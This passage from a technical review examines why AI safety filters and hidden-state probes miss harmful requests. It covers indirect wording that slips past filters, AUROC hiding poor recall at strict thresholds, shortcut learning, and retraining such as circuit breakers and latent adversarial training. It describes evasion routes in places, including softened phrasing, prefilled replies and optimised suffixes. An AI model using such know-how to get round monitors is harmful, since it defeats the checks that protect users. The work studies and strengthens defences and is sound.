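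The model might also answer the less serious requests, while the filters flag the more serious ones. Karne therefore divided the requests into eight kinds of harm. For the four text filters combined, the ratio stayed above 1 in every group, ranging from 1.1 to 1.9. Seriousness can still vary within a group, so the fall in flag rates between the blunt and indirect versions is stronger evidence, because it compares two versions of the same request.

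The main results also held for a second model, Qwen3-32B. It answered 482 of the indirect requests, and the best text filter missed 195 of the 470 requests that the model answered only after their wording was softened.

Claude's instructions were to change how explicit the wording was and keep the intent. Nobody optimised the wording against a filter, and the checks didn't use any filter's score. Bailey and colleagues, by contrast, searched for inputs that a probe would miss. A user who phrases a harmful request mildly may therefore get past a filter without knowing that it exists.

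### How AUROC can stay high

The two probes had AUROCs above 0.9 on the indirect requests but caught only about a fifth of those the model answered. Harmless prompts with low scores raise the AUROC, but the 1% threshold depends only on those with the highest scores.

Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A filter that flags 1% of harmless prompts needs a threshold of about 2.33. If every harmful request scores 1.8, each one ranks above 96% of harmless prompts, so the AUROC is 0.96. But the filter misses all of the harmful requests because their scores are below the threshold.

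Gao found a real case almost this extreme. A filter was meant to predict whether an AI agent would obey a malicious instruction planted in a tool's output. Its AUROC was 0.922, but at a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5%, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed. The limit applied to groups of ten attempts, which made the threshold stricter than the same limit on single attempts would have.

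Filters that reason before they give a verdict can also miss more harmful text when few false positives are allowed. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) tested a safety classifier that, at its default threshold, caught 76.9% of harmful text and flagged 15.3% of harmless text. At a 1% false-positive rate, it caught only 13.8% of harmful text, compared with 40.0% when it skipped the reasoning. Reasoning pushed its scores towards 0 or 1, so its mistakes looked as certain as its correct verdicts. The same may be true of gpt-oss-safeguard, which also reasons first. Its scores were so close to 1 that rounding noise decided some verdicts, and Karne had to take a majority vote over three runs.

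Loosening the threshold helps some filters a great deal. At a false-positive rate of 10%, which few services could accept, WildGuard missed only 39 of the 344 requests, but Llama Guard 3 still missed 272. When Karne applied the original thresholds to harmless prompts from a different collection of conversations, the filters flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of them instead of 1%. Tightening the thresholds to bring that rate back to 1% made every filter miss more of the 344 requests.

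### Adding a second filter

Companies often run several filters in the hope that one will catch what another misses. As Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) explain in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, the benefit depends on whether the filters fail on different inputs. If two filters miss shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of harmful requests, the share that both miss is

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

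where ρ is the correlation between their misses. Two filters that each miss half of the requests will both miss 25% if their misses are unrelated, but 35% if ρ is 0.4. In their own tests of seven safeguards, Alotaibi and Ahmed found that much of the shared failure came from the requests, some of which were easier to get answered whatever the safeguard.

Karne tried all 21 pairs of the seven filters, flagging a request if either filter did. With the thresholds unchanged, the best pair missed 108 of the 344 requests, compared with 153 for the best single filter. But the pair flagged 1.8% of harmless prompts, and gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed only 116 when it flagged the same share. When the pairs could flag at most 1% of harmless prompts, the best one missed 163, and all seven filters together missed 184. Averaging two filters' rankings beat the best single filter for only one pair, WildGuard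 and gpt-oss-safeguard, which missed 133.

The shared blind spot that Karne proposes explains only part of these results. Of the 21 pairs, 15 did miss requests together more often than unrelated filters would. But even if the best pair's misses had been unrelated, the pair would still have missed about 149 requests, hardly fewer than the best single filter. Most of the expected benefit disappeared because each filter needed a stricter threshold to keep the pair within 1%. These tests don't cover the combinations in some production systems, where a filter that takes little compute passes suspicious cases to a stronger one.

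### How wording changes the internal readings

Karne measured the harmfulness reading in Gemma's hidden states to find out why the model and the filters fail on the same requests. Zero is the average reading for harmless prompts, and each unit is one standard deviation of their readings. The indirect requests that Gemma refused averaged 3.1, and those it answered averaged 1.2. Latent Guard's threshold of 2.1 lies between the two averages.

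The harmfulness reading fell as the wording became milder. For the 344 requests, it was 3.8 units lower in the version the model answered than in the blunt version, and the refusal reading was 5.7 lower. Unlike DAN, milder wording lowers both readings, so a filter that uses the harmfulness reading is much less useful when the model fails to refuse. Mishra and colleagues also found that the reading at the end of the request missed harm in persuasively worded requests.

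The camouflage is only partial, since a reading of 1.2 is still higher than that of most harmless prompts. But the hidden states don't contain enough evidence of harm for this reading to detect most of the answered requests at a 1% false-positive rate.

Qwen3Guard is a language model, so Karne could read its hidden states in the same way. Its harmfulness reading was 2.1 units lower for the milder versions of the 344 requests. That correlation doesn't show that the wording caused the filter's verdicts, so Karne next changed the hidden states directly. Karne used half of the requests to compute an explicitness direction, which is the average difference between the hidden states of the blunt and indirect versions. Karne then added a shift in this direction to the filter's hidden states for the indirect requests in the other half, leaving their text unchanged. A shift of size 1 is as large as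 the average change from indirect to blunt wording. Gemma had answered all of these indirect requests, and the table gives the share that Qwen3Guard flagged.

| Size of shift | Explicitness direction | Same, without its harmfulness part | Direction from harmless requests | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 0.2 | 57% | 40% | 47% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 57% | 70% | 28% |
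| 1 | 100% | 85% | 96% | 26% |

The direction from harmless requests is the most informative comparison. Karne calculated it from 450 harmless prompts in blunt and indirect versions. Adding it still made the filter flag nearly every harmful request, so the filter seems to treat blunt wording itself as a sign of harm. Removing the harmfulness direction from the shift also left about half of the effect at moderate sizes. Karne acknowledges that information about harm may lie along other directions too, so this doesn't prove that the remaining effect comes from wording alone. The experiment covered one filter and shifted only harmful requests, so it doesn't show whether the same shift would make the filter flag harmless ones.

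### Why filters learn this shortcut

A filter can learn to rely on wording if the wording predicts the labels in its training data. In *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025) found that safe examples in WildGuard's training set are often questions, such as a request for video game tips, while harmful examples are often commands, so words like "What" and "How" predict the safe label. When the researchers strung together random words that were common in the harmful examples, WildGuard rejected more of these meaningless prompts as they got longer.

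These cues also help filters catch harmful prompts, so they can't simply be removed. Tasawong and colleagues estimated the effect of the words alone by shuffling the words in each prompt, then subtracted that effect from WildGuard's score. With the full correction for words linked to harm, the share of flagged prompts that were actually harmful rose from 69.2% to 75.0%, but recall fell from 93.6% to 86.3%.

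Small differences in wording can change a filter's score, even for plainly safe replies. In an example from *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025), a filter that scores replies from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe) gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a 0.98 but "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" a 0.41. Probes can also be sensitive to wording. *The Illusion of Intent* reports that removing telltale words reduced the AUROC of linear probes from 1.0 to below 0.10, which means the probes usually rated harmful prompts as safer than harmless ones.

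### Training on every wording

If the training data creates the shortcut, different data might remove it. Karne retrained Qwen3Guard on 450 of the requests and kept the other 197 for testing. Gemma had answered the indirect versions of 105 of those 197. After each round of training, Karne reset the threshold so that the filter flagged 1% of ordinary harmless prompts.

| Training data | Answered requests caught | Indirect harmless prompts flagged | Harmless prompts with alarming words flagged | Average recall on 24 other test sets |
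|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original filter) | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44% |
| Harmful requests in their original wording | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 46% |
| Harmful requests in all three wordings | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64% |
| Harmful and harmless requests in all three wordings | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55% |
| The same, plus harmless requests with alarming words and a penalty | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% | 52% |

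Training the filter on all three wordings of the harmful requests but not the harmless ones replaced one shortcut with another. The filter caught nearly every test request, but it also flagged 16.1% of harmless prompts in indirect wording, because it had seen rewritten indirect text only with the unsafe label. Adding all three wordings of the harmless requests removed most of these false positives. Recall on answered requests was then 89%, while the original filter reached only 68% even with a threshold that flagged 10% of harmless prompts.

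The retrained filter flagged 9.4% of harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program. This rate was higher than before retraining, but not because of using all three wordings, since training on the original harmful requests raised it even more. *GLiGuard* (2026), which introduces a much smaller text filter, also names sensitivity to harmless trigger words as a problem for future work.

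The usual remedy is to train on hard negatives, which are safe prompts that resemble harmful ones. Karne added 1,350 of them, and average recall on the other test sets fell from 55% back to 44%, while the filter barely improved on harmless prompts with alarming words. On persuasively worded requests, recall fell from 36% to under 4%. The hard negatives were mostly indirect requests on sensitive subjects, all labeled safe, so the filter learned to treat their style as a sign of safety, and persuasive harmful requests have a similar style. The damage was worse when the training data included the harmful requests only in their original wording, with recall on requests the model answered dropping to 4%, far below the original filter's.

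*When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in filters that judge replies. In WildGuard's training data, all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts were labeled harmless. Filters trained on data like this tended to treat refusal language as evidence that a reply was safe, even when the rest of it was harmful. This tendency was much weaker in filters whose training data included more varied safe replies.

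Karne's last version trains the filter on prompts that contain alarming words but are labeled safe, at all three levels of explicitness. It also penalizes the filter when its scores for harmless training prompts move away from the original filter's. This version roughly halved the false positives on alarming words, to 4.8%, but recall on persuasively worded requests fell from 36% to 23%.

The method also worked on Llama Guard 3, but with more false positives. Training on all wordings of harmful and harmless requests raised its recall on answered requests from 5% to 91%, but it then flagged 30% of harmless prompts that contained alarming words. The final version reduced this to 13%.

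Pinneri and Louizos use a related method that needs no human labels. They have a filter score several paraphrases of the same reply, then train it to score them all similarly. Across six filters, this reduced the variation between paraphrases by about 58%. But the training target comes from the filter's own scores, so the method can't correct a filter that misjudges every paraphrase. Karne's method avoids this problem by labelling each request by its intent, but its rewritten requests are all single messages in English. Karne retrained only text filters, so it isn't known whether the same examples would make a probe less dependent on wording.

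## What monitors of internal states actually read

A probe's score may depend on the harm in a request, on wording that often accompanies harm, or on the model's decision to refuse. A probe that only detects that decision adds little protection beyond the model's refusals.

### Probes that learned the wording

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained classifiers on the last layer's hidden state at the end of each prompt. Accuracy was above 98% when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts. They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in the harmful prompts with harmless ones, keeping the grammar and length the same. One question about making a weapon became "How to make a bread". A classifier that detects harm should label these prompts harmless.

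The classifiers wrongly flagged 63% to 92% of the cleaned prompts. After GPT-4o paraphrased cleaned prompts from two of the collections so that they no longer followed the original pattern, the classifiers flagged only 0% to 17% of them. The content was harmless both times, so the classifiers must have been reacting mostly to the phrasing. They also flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, a public test set of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

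The classifiers also missed harmful prompts from unfamiliar sources. After training on one collection of harmful prompts, they did worse than random guessing on two others, recognising at most 43% of the prompts and in some cases less than 1%.

Wang and colleagues trained a classifier that only counts words and short phrases, and its accuracy on prompts from familiar collections was mostly above 95%. High accuracy on the first test is therefore weak evidence that a probe uses anything beyond vocabulary.

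Wang and colleagues also asked the models directly whether prompts were safe, and the models were right at least 96% of the time. They conclude that the models understand harm but that probes fail to use this understanding. But they asked only about prompts from the original collections, not the cleaned ones. The probes' training data also contained no harmless prompts phrased like the harmful ones, so the probes couldn't learn from it to ignore phrasing. Their failure therefore doesn't show that the hidden states lack information about harm.

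### How Latent Guard scores a request

Latent Guard, the filter that Zhao and colleagues built on their harmfulness reading, compares the hidden state at the last instruction token with two averages at every layer:

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{\ell=0}^{L}\Big[\cos\big(h_\ell(x),\mu_\ell^{+}\big) - \cos\big(h_\ell(x),\mu_\ell^{-}\big)\Big]$$

Here *L* is the number of layers, and layer 0 is the list of numbers that the model starts with. At each layer, μ⁺ is the average state for harmful requests that the model refused, and μ⁻ is the average for harmless requests that it answered. If a request's state at one layer has a cosine of 0.9 with μ⁺ and 0.6 with μ⁻, that layer contributes 0.3. If the only other layer contributes −0.2, the score is their average, 0.05. Latent Guard flags any request that scores zero or more.

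In Qwen2, Latent Guard, which monitors internal states, detected 75% of harmful prompts that had got the model to answer, while the text filter Llama Guard 3 detected 17.8%. Mishra and colleagues tested 38 monitors of this kind across 15 open models. The monitors differed in scoring method, training set and token position, which was either the last instruction token or the last template token.

The main test used 2,248 reworded prompts, 1,712 harmful and 536 harmless. The rewording made each prompt look like the opposite kind. Some harmful requests came with a respectable-sounding justification, and some harmless ones contained alarming words, as in "Create a 3-step plan to assassinate procrastination." Other prompts placed harmful or harmless requests inside the same kind of jailbreak. Nobody had adjusted the wording to get past a particular filter.

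### Using models that disagree

A score that is higher for refused requests doesn't necessarily follow the model's decision, because models tend to refuse requests that look harmful. Mishra and colleagues' test on requests that two models disagree about avoids this problem. For models A and B, the measure is

$$\Pi = \pi_A + \pi_B - 1$$

where π_A is the AUROC with which model A's score separates the requests A refused from those it answered, and π_B is the same for model B.

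Suppose models A and B score each request identically, and these scores rank A's refused requests above its answered ones in 70% of pairs. B refused exactly the requests that A answered, so the same scores rank B's refused requests higher in 30% of pairs. The two AUROCs add up to 1, so Π is 0. If each model instead had its own scores that ranked its refused requests higher in 70% of pairs, Π would be 0.4.

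On the reworded prompts, Π was between 0.05 and 0.15 at the last instruction token for all 19 readers, including those Mishra and colleagues built specifically to detect refusal. At the last template token, Latent Guard's Π was 0.42, close to the 0.49 for the model's own probability of starting with a refusal. The test can't detect any part of the refusal decision that all the models share.

The two positions gave different results on a harmless request for synonyms of "happy" to "murder" in an essay. Llama-3-8B answered the request, and Latent Guard flagged it only at the last instruction token, apparently because of the word "murder". Gemma-3-12B refused the request, and Latent Guard flagged it only at the last template token, repeating the model's mistake.

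### Independent readings that catch no more than refusal

The score's independence from refusal is useful only if the score also detects harm. A model's refusals can also be treated as a filter, with a measurable recall and false-positive rate. Mishra and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a phrase from a fixed list. By this rule, the typical model refused 32.1% of the harmful reworded prompts and 4.5% of the harmless ones. They set each filter's threshold so that it flagged the same number of harmless prompts as the model had refused.

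The table gives medians over the 15 models. Each filter was trained on the same 2,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless examples, except Llama Guard 3, which came already trained. All the hidden-state filters read the last instruction token.

| Filter | What it reads | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard | Hidden states | 0.65 | 24.1% |
| Linear probe | Hidden states | 0.81 | 31.5% |
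| Small neural network | Hidden states | 0.81 | 36.0% |
| Word-frequency classifier | Text | 0.75 | 23.9% |
| Linear classifier on sentence embeddings | Text | 0.79 | 32.7% |
| Small neural network on sentence embeddings | Text | 0.81 | 34.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Text | 0.81 | 39.5% |

A sentence embedding is a list of numbers that a separate, small model produces to summarise a text. The classifiers that used embeddings did about as well as the probes, even without access to the chat models' hidden states. The probes therefore seem to have detected little about harm that a small text model could not. The small neural network on hidden states caught slightly more than refusal did, but its advantage was clear in only two models, and in two others it was clearly worse.

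The original Latent Guard, trained on 100 examples of each kind, did worse than the version in the table. It caught 22.5% of the harmful prompts. It caught clearly fewer than refusal did in 13 models and clearly more in none. The word-frequency classifier had a higher AUROC than Latent Guard in every model. Extra training examples helped Latent Guard very little, because its score uses only the averages of the two groups.

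### Better detection that follows refusal

Latent Guard caught 43.9% of the harmful prompts when Mishra and colleagues used the same training examples and scoring method at the last template token. It clearly beat refusal in 12 models and was clearly worse in none. To see where the gain came from, they separated the harmful prompts that the model refused from those it answered. In the typical model:

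- The model refused 32% of the harmful prompts, and Latent Guard flagged 94% of those. It missed the other 6%, which cost 0.32 × 0.06, or about 0.02.
- The model answered the remaining 68%, and Latent Guard flagged 18% of those. This added 0.68 × 0.18, or about 0.12.

The gain calculated from these figures is about 0.10, or 10 percentage points, but the reported median gain is 0.074. The two differ because each figure is a separate median over the 15 models, and combining medians need not give the median gain. The calculation does work within a single model. For Gemma-3-12B, it gives 0.675 × 0.24 − 0.325 × 0.05 = 0.146, close to the reported 0.147.

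The gain comes entirely from prompts counted as answered, so it matters whether the model really helped. Mishra and colleagues had a language model check 135 replies that their phrase list counted as answers to harmful prompts. Only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised answers, or refusals that used none of the listed phrases. Much of the apparent advantage over refusal may therefore come from refusals and near-refusals that the phrase list missed.

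Some of the gain is probably real. Latent Guard flagged some prompts at this position that the phrase list had counted as answered, and the researchers read the openings of 12 replies to such prompts. Three or four of the replies complied outright, but 12 is too few to estimate how often this happens.

Probes trained at the same position on more examples of harm give further evidence that this filter reads the refusal decision. If a probe were learning to judge harm, more examples should help it. With 100 examples of each kind, a linear probe caught 8.2 percentage points more harmful prompts than refusal did. With 2,000, it caught 2.5 points fewer, and Π fell from 0.25 to 0.12. The additional examples seem to have made the probe rely less on the refusal decision, which had been its most useful signal.

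The same pattern held across all 38 readers. Those with Π of 0.18 or less had a median gain over refusal of at most 3 points, while those with Π of 0.25 or more gained 4 to 10 points. No reader had a Π between 0.18 and 0.25. But following refusal closely doesn't guarantee a gain, because the model's probability of starting with a refusal had the highest Π and still caught no more than refusal itself.

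Karne found that milder wording hides harm from both the model and the filter, which fits the results at the last instruction token. At the last template token, the filter shares the model's mistakes more directly, because it reads the model's decision.

### Where probes did better

Probes had a clear advantage on harmful requests with a persuasive justification. The models refused only 4.7% of these, while readers at the last instruction token caught up to 26%. On these requests, the linear probe trained on 2,000 examples of each kind had an AUROC 0.11 higher than the linear classifier on sentence embeddings, and it was better in all 15 models. The hidden states therefore contain useful information here that the embeddings lack. However, the models refused 64.8% of harmful requests reworded with slang, misspellings or technical terms, and most readers at this position caught fewer.

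Another exception appeared when Mishra and colleagues set the threshold using only the harmless prompts with alarming words. Probes trained on 2,000 examples of each kind then caught 47 to 57 percentage points more harmful prompts than refusal did. The text classifier, a small neural network on sentence embeddings, gained only 3.4 points from the same examples. The probes had learned to ignore alarming words much better than the text classifier had.

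With that threshold, the linear probe at the last instruction token flagged 59% of the harmless requests inside jailbreaks, while the models refused about 4% of them. The probe raised fewer false alarms over frightening words but more over jailbreak wording. It could still suit a service whose users often write about alarming subjects but rarely use elaborate role-play.

A text-based system did much better than any of the probes. Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe, takes a prompt and a written definition of harm and returns the probability that the prompt is harmful. It caught 66.8% of the harmful prompts at the same false-positive rate as refusal, including about half of those the models had answered. Many prompts that the probes missed therefore contained enough evidence in their text to be identified as harmful. TypeSafe has not published Jev's size or training data, so the comparison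 doesn't show whether a better probe could extract the same evidence from the models' hidden states.

Mishra and colleagues did not test probes that combine many token positions, as some production filters do. Their thresholds also depended on only about 24 flagged harmless prompts per model, so small differences between filters are uncertain. The large difference between the two token positions is more reliable because it appeared in most of the models.

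### Reading one layer at a time

Averaging over every layer could hide a good signal at one of them, so Mishra and colleagues also calculated Latent Guard's score at each layer. At the last template token, the score began to catch more than refusal did only at about the depth where it also began to follow the model's decision. No layer at either position gave a score that was both independent of refusal and better than it. This result covers only one scoring method, and because it uses medians over models, a particular model could still have such a layer.

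Changing layers didn't make Wang and colleagues' classifiers accurate either. The researchers trained classifiers on the first, middle and last layers of three models and tested them on a collection of harmful prompts not used in training. Accuracy was 23% to 33% at the first layer, 32% to 46% at the middle layer and 34% to 43% at the last.

Combining layers gives a small improvement. *Geometry-Lite* (Sim and Park, 2026) measured how far each layer's state lay on the safe or unsafe side of several boundaries, then trained a classifier on a summary of these distances. Over nine models and seven test sets, this raised the average AUROC from 0.941 for the best single layer to 0.955. The gain was larger at strict thresholds, with recall rising by 7.9 percentage points at a 3% false-positive rate. But Sim and Park read the last template token and did not test whether the score followed refusal,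 so the improvement may come partly from detecting more accurately whether the model has decided to refuse.

Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, looked at how uncertain a model is about the next token as it reads a prompt. They converted the hidden states at eight layers into next-token probabilities, using the table of weights that the model normally applies only after its last layer. They then measured the entropy of these probabilities:

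$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log_2 p_v$$

Here *p_v* is the probability of token *v*. Probabilities of 84%, 11% and 4% have an entropy of about 0.8 bits, while three equally likely tokens have about 1.6 bits, the maximum for three. The average entropy of a prompt was an unreliable sign of harm. A better sign was how often entropy moved in a particular direction from one token to the next. On harmful prompts, entropy tended to fall in Llama and Qwen but rise in Gemma.

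The signal was strongest in the middle and later layers. About 69% of the way through the layers, its AUROC averaged 0.941 in Llama and Qwen and 0.759 in Gemma. By the last layer, it had dropped to 0.865 in Llama and 0.929 in Qwen. Nikolenko and colleagues didn't record whether the models refused, so they can't tell whether this signal is independent of refusal.

The best layer to probe can also depend on the test prompts. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, trained linear probes on each layer of two models. In Qwen2.5-7B, the best layer was 13 of 28 when the harmless prompts were ordinary instructions, but 23 when the harmless and harmful prompts came from XSTest and looked alike. In Aya-Expanse-8B, it moved from 3 to 20 of 32. A few early layers may be enough to recognise telltale words, while telling similar-looking requests apart seems to need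 more processing.

### How harmless prompts change the score

Nikolenko and colleagues repeated their test with harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a request to explain how to dispose of medical waste. The average AUROC fell to about 0.35 in Llama and Qwen and 0.44 in Gemma. At 0.35, the harmless prompt scored higher in about two-thirds of harmless-harmful pairs. Complete overlap between the two groups would give about 0.5, so the overlap they offer as an explanation does not account for values this low. The entropy signal apparently reflected features of style or structure that were stronger in the harmless look-alikes than in the harmful prompts.

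A filter's AUROC therefore depends partly on the choice of test prompts. If the harmful prompts are short commands and the harmless ones are long conversations, a filter can score well by measuring length. Balani and Panda found that prompt length alone had an AUROC of 0.69 on their easier comparison, but only 0.53 on XSTest.

Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, tested five probes, unchanged, on 70 pairs of requests. Each pair had one harmful and one harmless request on the same topic, with similar phrasing. The probes' AUROC was at least 0.996 on ordinary test sets but only 0.70 to 0.86 on these pairs. The harmful request scored higher than its harmless partner in 83% to 93% of pairs, but scores varied so much between topics that no single threshold worked well. At their original thresholds, the probes caught at least 94% of the harmful requests but also flagged 69% to 99% of the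 harmless ones.

The same probes flagged at most 1.2% of the safe prompts in XSTest, whereas Wang and colleagues' classifiers flagged 40% to 80% of them. Results can vary with both the probe and the prompts, so testing a probe on one difficult set of harmless prompts is not enough to show that it is safe to use.

When Schwarz trained new classifiers on the matched pairs in three models, they reached an AUROC of 0.98 or higher on held-out pairs. The hidden states therefore contained the distinction that the original probes had missed. But a word-frequency classifier with the same training reached 0.955, so much of the distinction was also available from the text alone.

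Balani and Panda's English results agree with this, since a probe trained on look-alike prompts separated new ones with an AUROC of 0.997. When they translated the prompts into languages with little training data, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.79 in Swahili and Telugu and 0.56 in Amharic. Testing only on easy comparisons would have missed the problem, because the AUROC there was at least 0.977 in all three languages. Poor translation probably doesn't explain the whole drop. Telugu and Vietnamese translations were of similar measured quality, but the look-alike prompts lowered the AUROC by 0.208 in Telugu and only 0.019 in Vietnamese.

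A probe can also learn to recognise where a prompt came from. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) combined 18 datasets, 11 of which were entirely harmful or entirely harmless, so recognising one of those 11 was enough to label its prompts correctly. A linear probe had an AUROC of 0.996 when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts. When Fomin kept each dataset out of training and tested on it afterwards, which estimates how a probe will handle prompts from a new source, the AUROC was 0.912. The probes are still useful at that level, and they beat several text filters on attacks hidden in documents and tool outputs.

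Similar shortcuts affect filters that check whether text breaks a specific rule. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) reports that a word-count model could solve four of seven public test sets without being given the rules. High scores on those four tests therefore can't show that a filter compares the text with the rule.

The choice of harmless prompts also helps explain why Latent Guard looked so good at first. Mishra and colleagues set a threshold that flagged about 1% of ordinary harmless prompts. At that threshold, a probe with 2,000 examples of each kind flagged 72% of the persuasive harmful prompts that models had answered and 79% of the answered jailbreaks. These rates support Zhao and colleagues' view that hidden states still reveal harm when a jailbreak succeeds, but the probe also flagged 35% of the reworded harmless prompts. When Mishra and colleagues used those reworded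 prompts to set the threshold instead, the probe caught no more harmful prompts than the models refused.

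## Retraining models so that harmful states stand apart

If a filter can't tell harmful states from harmless ones, a developer can also retrain the model that produces them. Researchers have tried several versions of this approach. Some versions train the model to give harmful text distinctive hidden states, which a filter could detect more easily. Others make it harder for the model to start or finish a harmful reply, whatever its hidden states look like.

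### Safety training that fades after a few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that ordinary safety training mainly changes the opening of a reply. On 330 harmful requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the same requests, but only 2.1% when the researchers started its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot". Training can therefore produce most refusals by changing only the first few words, since even a base model tends to continue a refusal that has already begun.

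To see where training had changed the models, Qi and colleagues ran both versions on harmful answers and compared their next-token probabilities at each position:

$$D = \sum_v p_{\text{safe}}(v)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{safe}}(v)}{p_{\text{base}}(v)}$$

Here *p*_safe(*v*) and *p*_base(*v*) are the probabilities that the safety-trained model and the base model give to token *v*. This measure, called KL divergence, is zero if training changed nothing. If there were only two possible tokens and training raised the probability of "Sorry" from 10% to 90%, it would be 1.76. In both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer is under way, the safety-trained model continues it much as the base model would.

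*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) explains why training has this effect. In ordinary fine-tuning, the push on the score of the correct token is 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gives that token. If the first word of a refusal has a probability of 0.1, the push is 0.9. After "I apologize, but I", the word "cannot" might have a probability of 0.99, so the push is only 0.01. Lyu and colleagues prove a general version of this for fine-tuning on refusals and for DPO, assuming the model is almost certain of every later token. In the two Llama models they measured, the probability of later tokens was only around 0.5, so the real effect is weaker than in the proof.

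Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 replies that begin harmfully and then switch to a refusal, mixed with ordinary instructions. When given the first 40 tokens of a harmful answer, the model continued harmfully in 4.5% of cases, down from 57.0% before the training. The success rate of an attack that adds an optimised string to the request fell from 65.6% to 19.0%. Both were standard attacks, not ones designed around the new training. The model's win rate on ordinary instructions fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

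Extending safety training further into the reply may not be enough. Lyu and colleagues found that a short harmful passage can redirect a model even after a long refusal, so they argue that training should teach models to recover at any point. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), training on preference pairs in stages suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO at positions 20 to 100. But *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes current safety training as shallow, and moves the safety decision into an assessment that the model writes before its answer. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) calls deep alignment an open challenge.

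### Training on the hidden states themselves

Two methods from 2024 act on the hidden states directly. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, retrain a model so that harmful text no longer produces the states it used to. A frozen copy supplies the old state *h*_old for comparison with the new state *h*_new, and training lowers

$$c_1 \max\big(0, \cos(h_{\text{old}}, h_{\text{new}})\big) + c_2 \lVert h_{\text{old}} - h_{\text{new}} \rVert$$

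The first term applies to harmful text and the second to harmless text. If the old state for a harmful text is (3, 4), a new state of (4, −3) makes the first term zero, because the two states are perpendicular. The model then can't continue the harmful answer as before, and it usually refuses or produces incoherent text. The second term keeps states for harmless text where they were. Its weight, *c*₂, rises during training, while the first term's weight, *c*₁, falls.

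In Mistral-7B, retraining with circuit breakers reduced the average success rate of attacks from 76.7% to 9.8%. The model's score on a conversation test dropped only from 7.60 to 7.53, but it refused 3.4% of ordinary user requests, up from 2.0%. When Zou and colleagues ran a harmful text through the retrained Llama-3-8B, the model's hidden states changed sharply from layer 10 onwards. They suggest that a probe could detect this change and stop the reply, so the retraining could also help a filter.

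The original tests of circuit breakers included attackers with access to the model's weights, but Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, made a few changes to one of these attacks and succeeded every time. The attack directly changes the numbers that represent the input text, which a chatbot's users cannot do. The result therefore disproves a strong claim of robustness, but it does not show that ordinary prompts would work.

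Latent adversarial training, in contrast, doesn't require harmful states to move at all. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, look for a small change δ to the hidden states of a harmful request that makes the harmful answer as likely as possible. They then train the model to refuse despite that change:

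$$\min_\theta \; \mathcal{L}\big(h + \delta^*,\, \text{refusal}\big), \qquad \delta^* = \arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(h + \delta,\, \text{harmful answer}\big)$$

The loss *L* is low when the model gives the stated reply a high probability. θ denotes the model's weights, and ε limits the size of the change. The model thus learns to refuse throughout a region of states around each harmful request, including some that look less harmful than the original state.

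Sheshadri and colleagues applied the method at four layers of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, along with a similar method that alters the model's input numbers. In Llama-3-8B, attacks that supplied the start of the reply succeeded 6.8% of the time after training, down from 48.8%. The MMLU score also fell, from 63.8% to 61.3%. After running standard attacks, they tried to break the model by hand and found it difficult but possible. They say their results "support but do not yet confirm" that the training removes the mechanisms behind harmful behaviour.

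### Keeping harmful replies distinct

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) address separation most directly in *Align in Depth*. They first measured how well linear probes could distinguish harmful from harmless text in Llama-3-8B. At the end of the prompt, probes were nearly perfect on plainly worded requests but only about 80% accurate on requests disguised by two jailbreaks, one of them CodeAttack. These probes had been trained on disguised requests of the same kind, so poorly chosen training examples don't explain the drop. Accuracy was still well above chance, so the camouflage was only partial.

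In the replies, separation decreased as the harmful text grew longer. Chua and colleagues found that some jailbroken replies resemble ordinary harmful text. The two results are compatible because Chua and colleagues computed their directions from only the first 32 tokens.

Zhang and colleagues' method, DeepAlign, has another model rewrite each harmful request as a harmless one with similar wording, and then collects a safe answer to it. Training lowers

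$$-\cos\big(h_{\text{new}},\; h_{\text{safe}} - h_{\text{harmful}}\big)$$

where *h*_safe comes from the harmless conversation and *h*_harmful from a conversation that starts to answer the harmful request. The new state for the harmful conversation therefore moves away from the harmful example and towards the safe one. The loss covers the last few tokens of the harmful opening and the safe text that should follow. A second loss keeps the states of harmless conversations close to their original directions.

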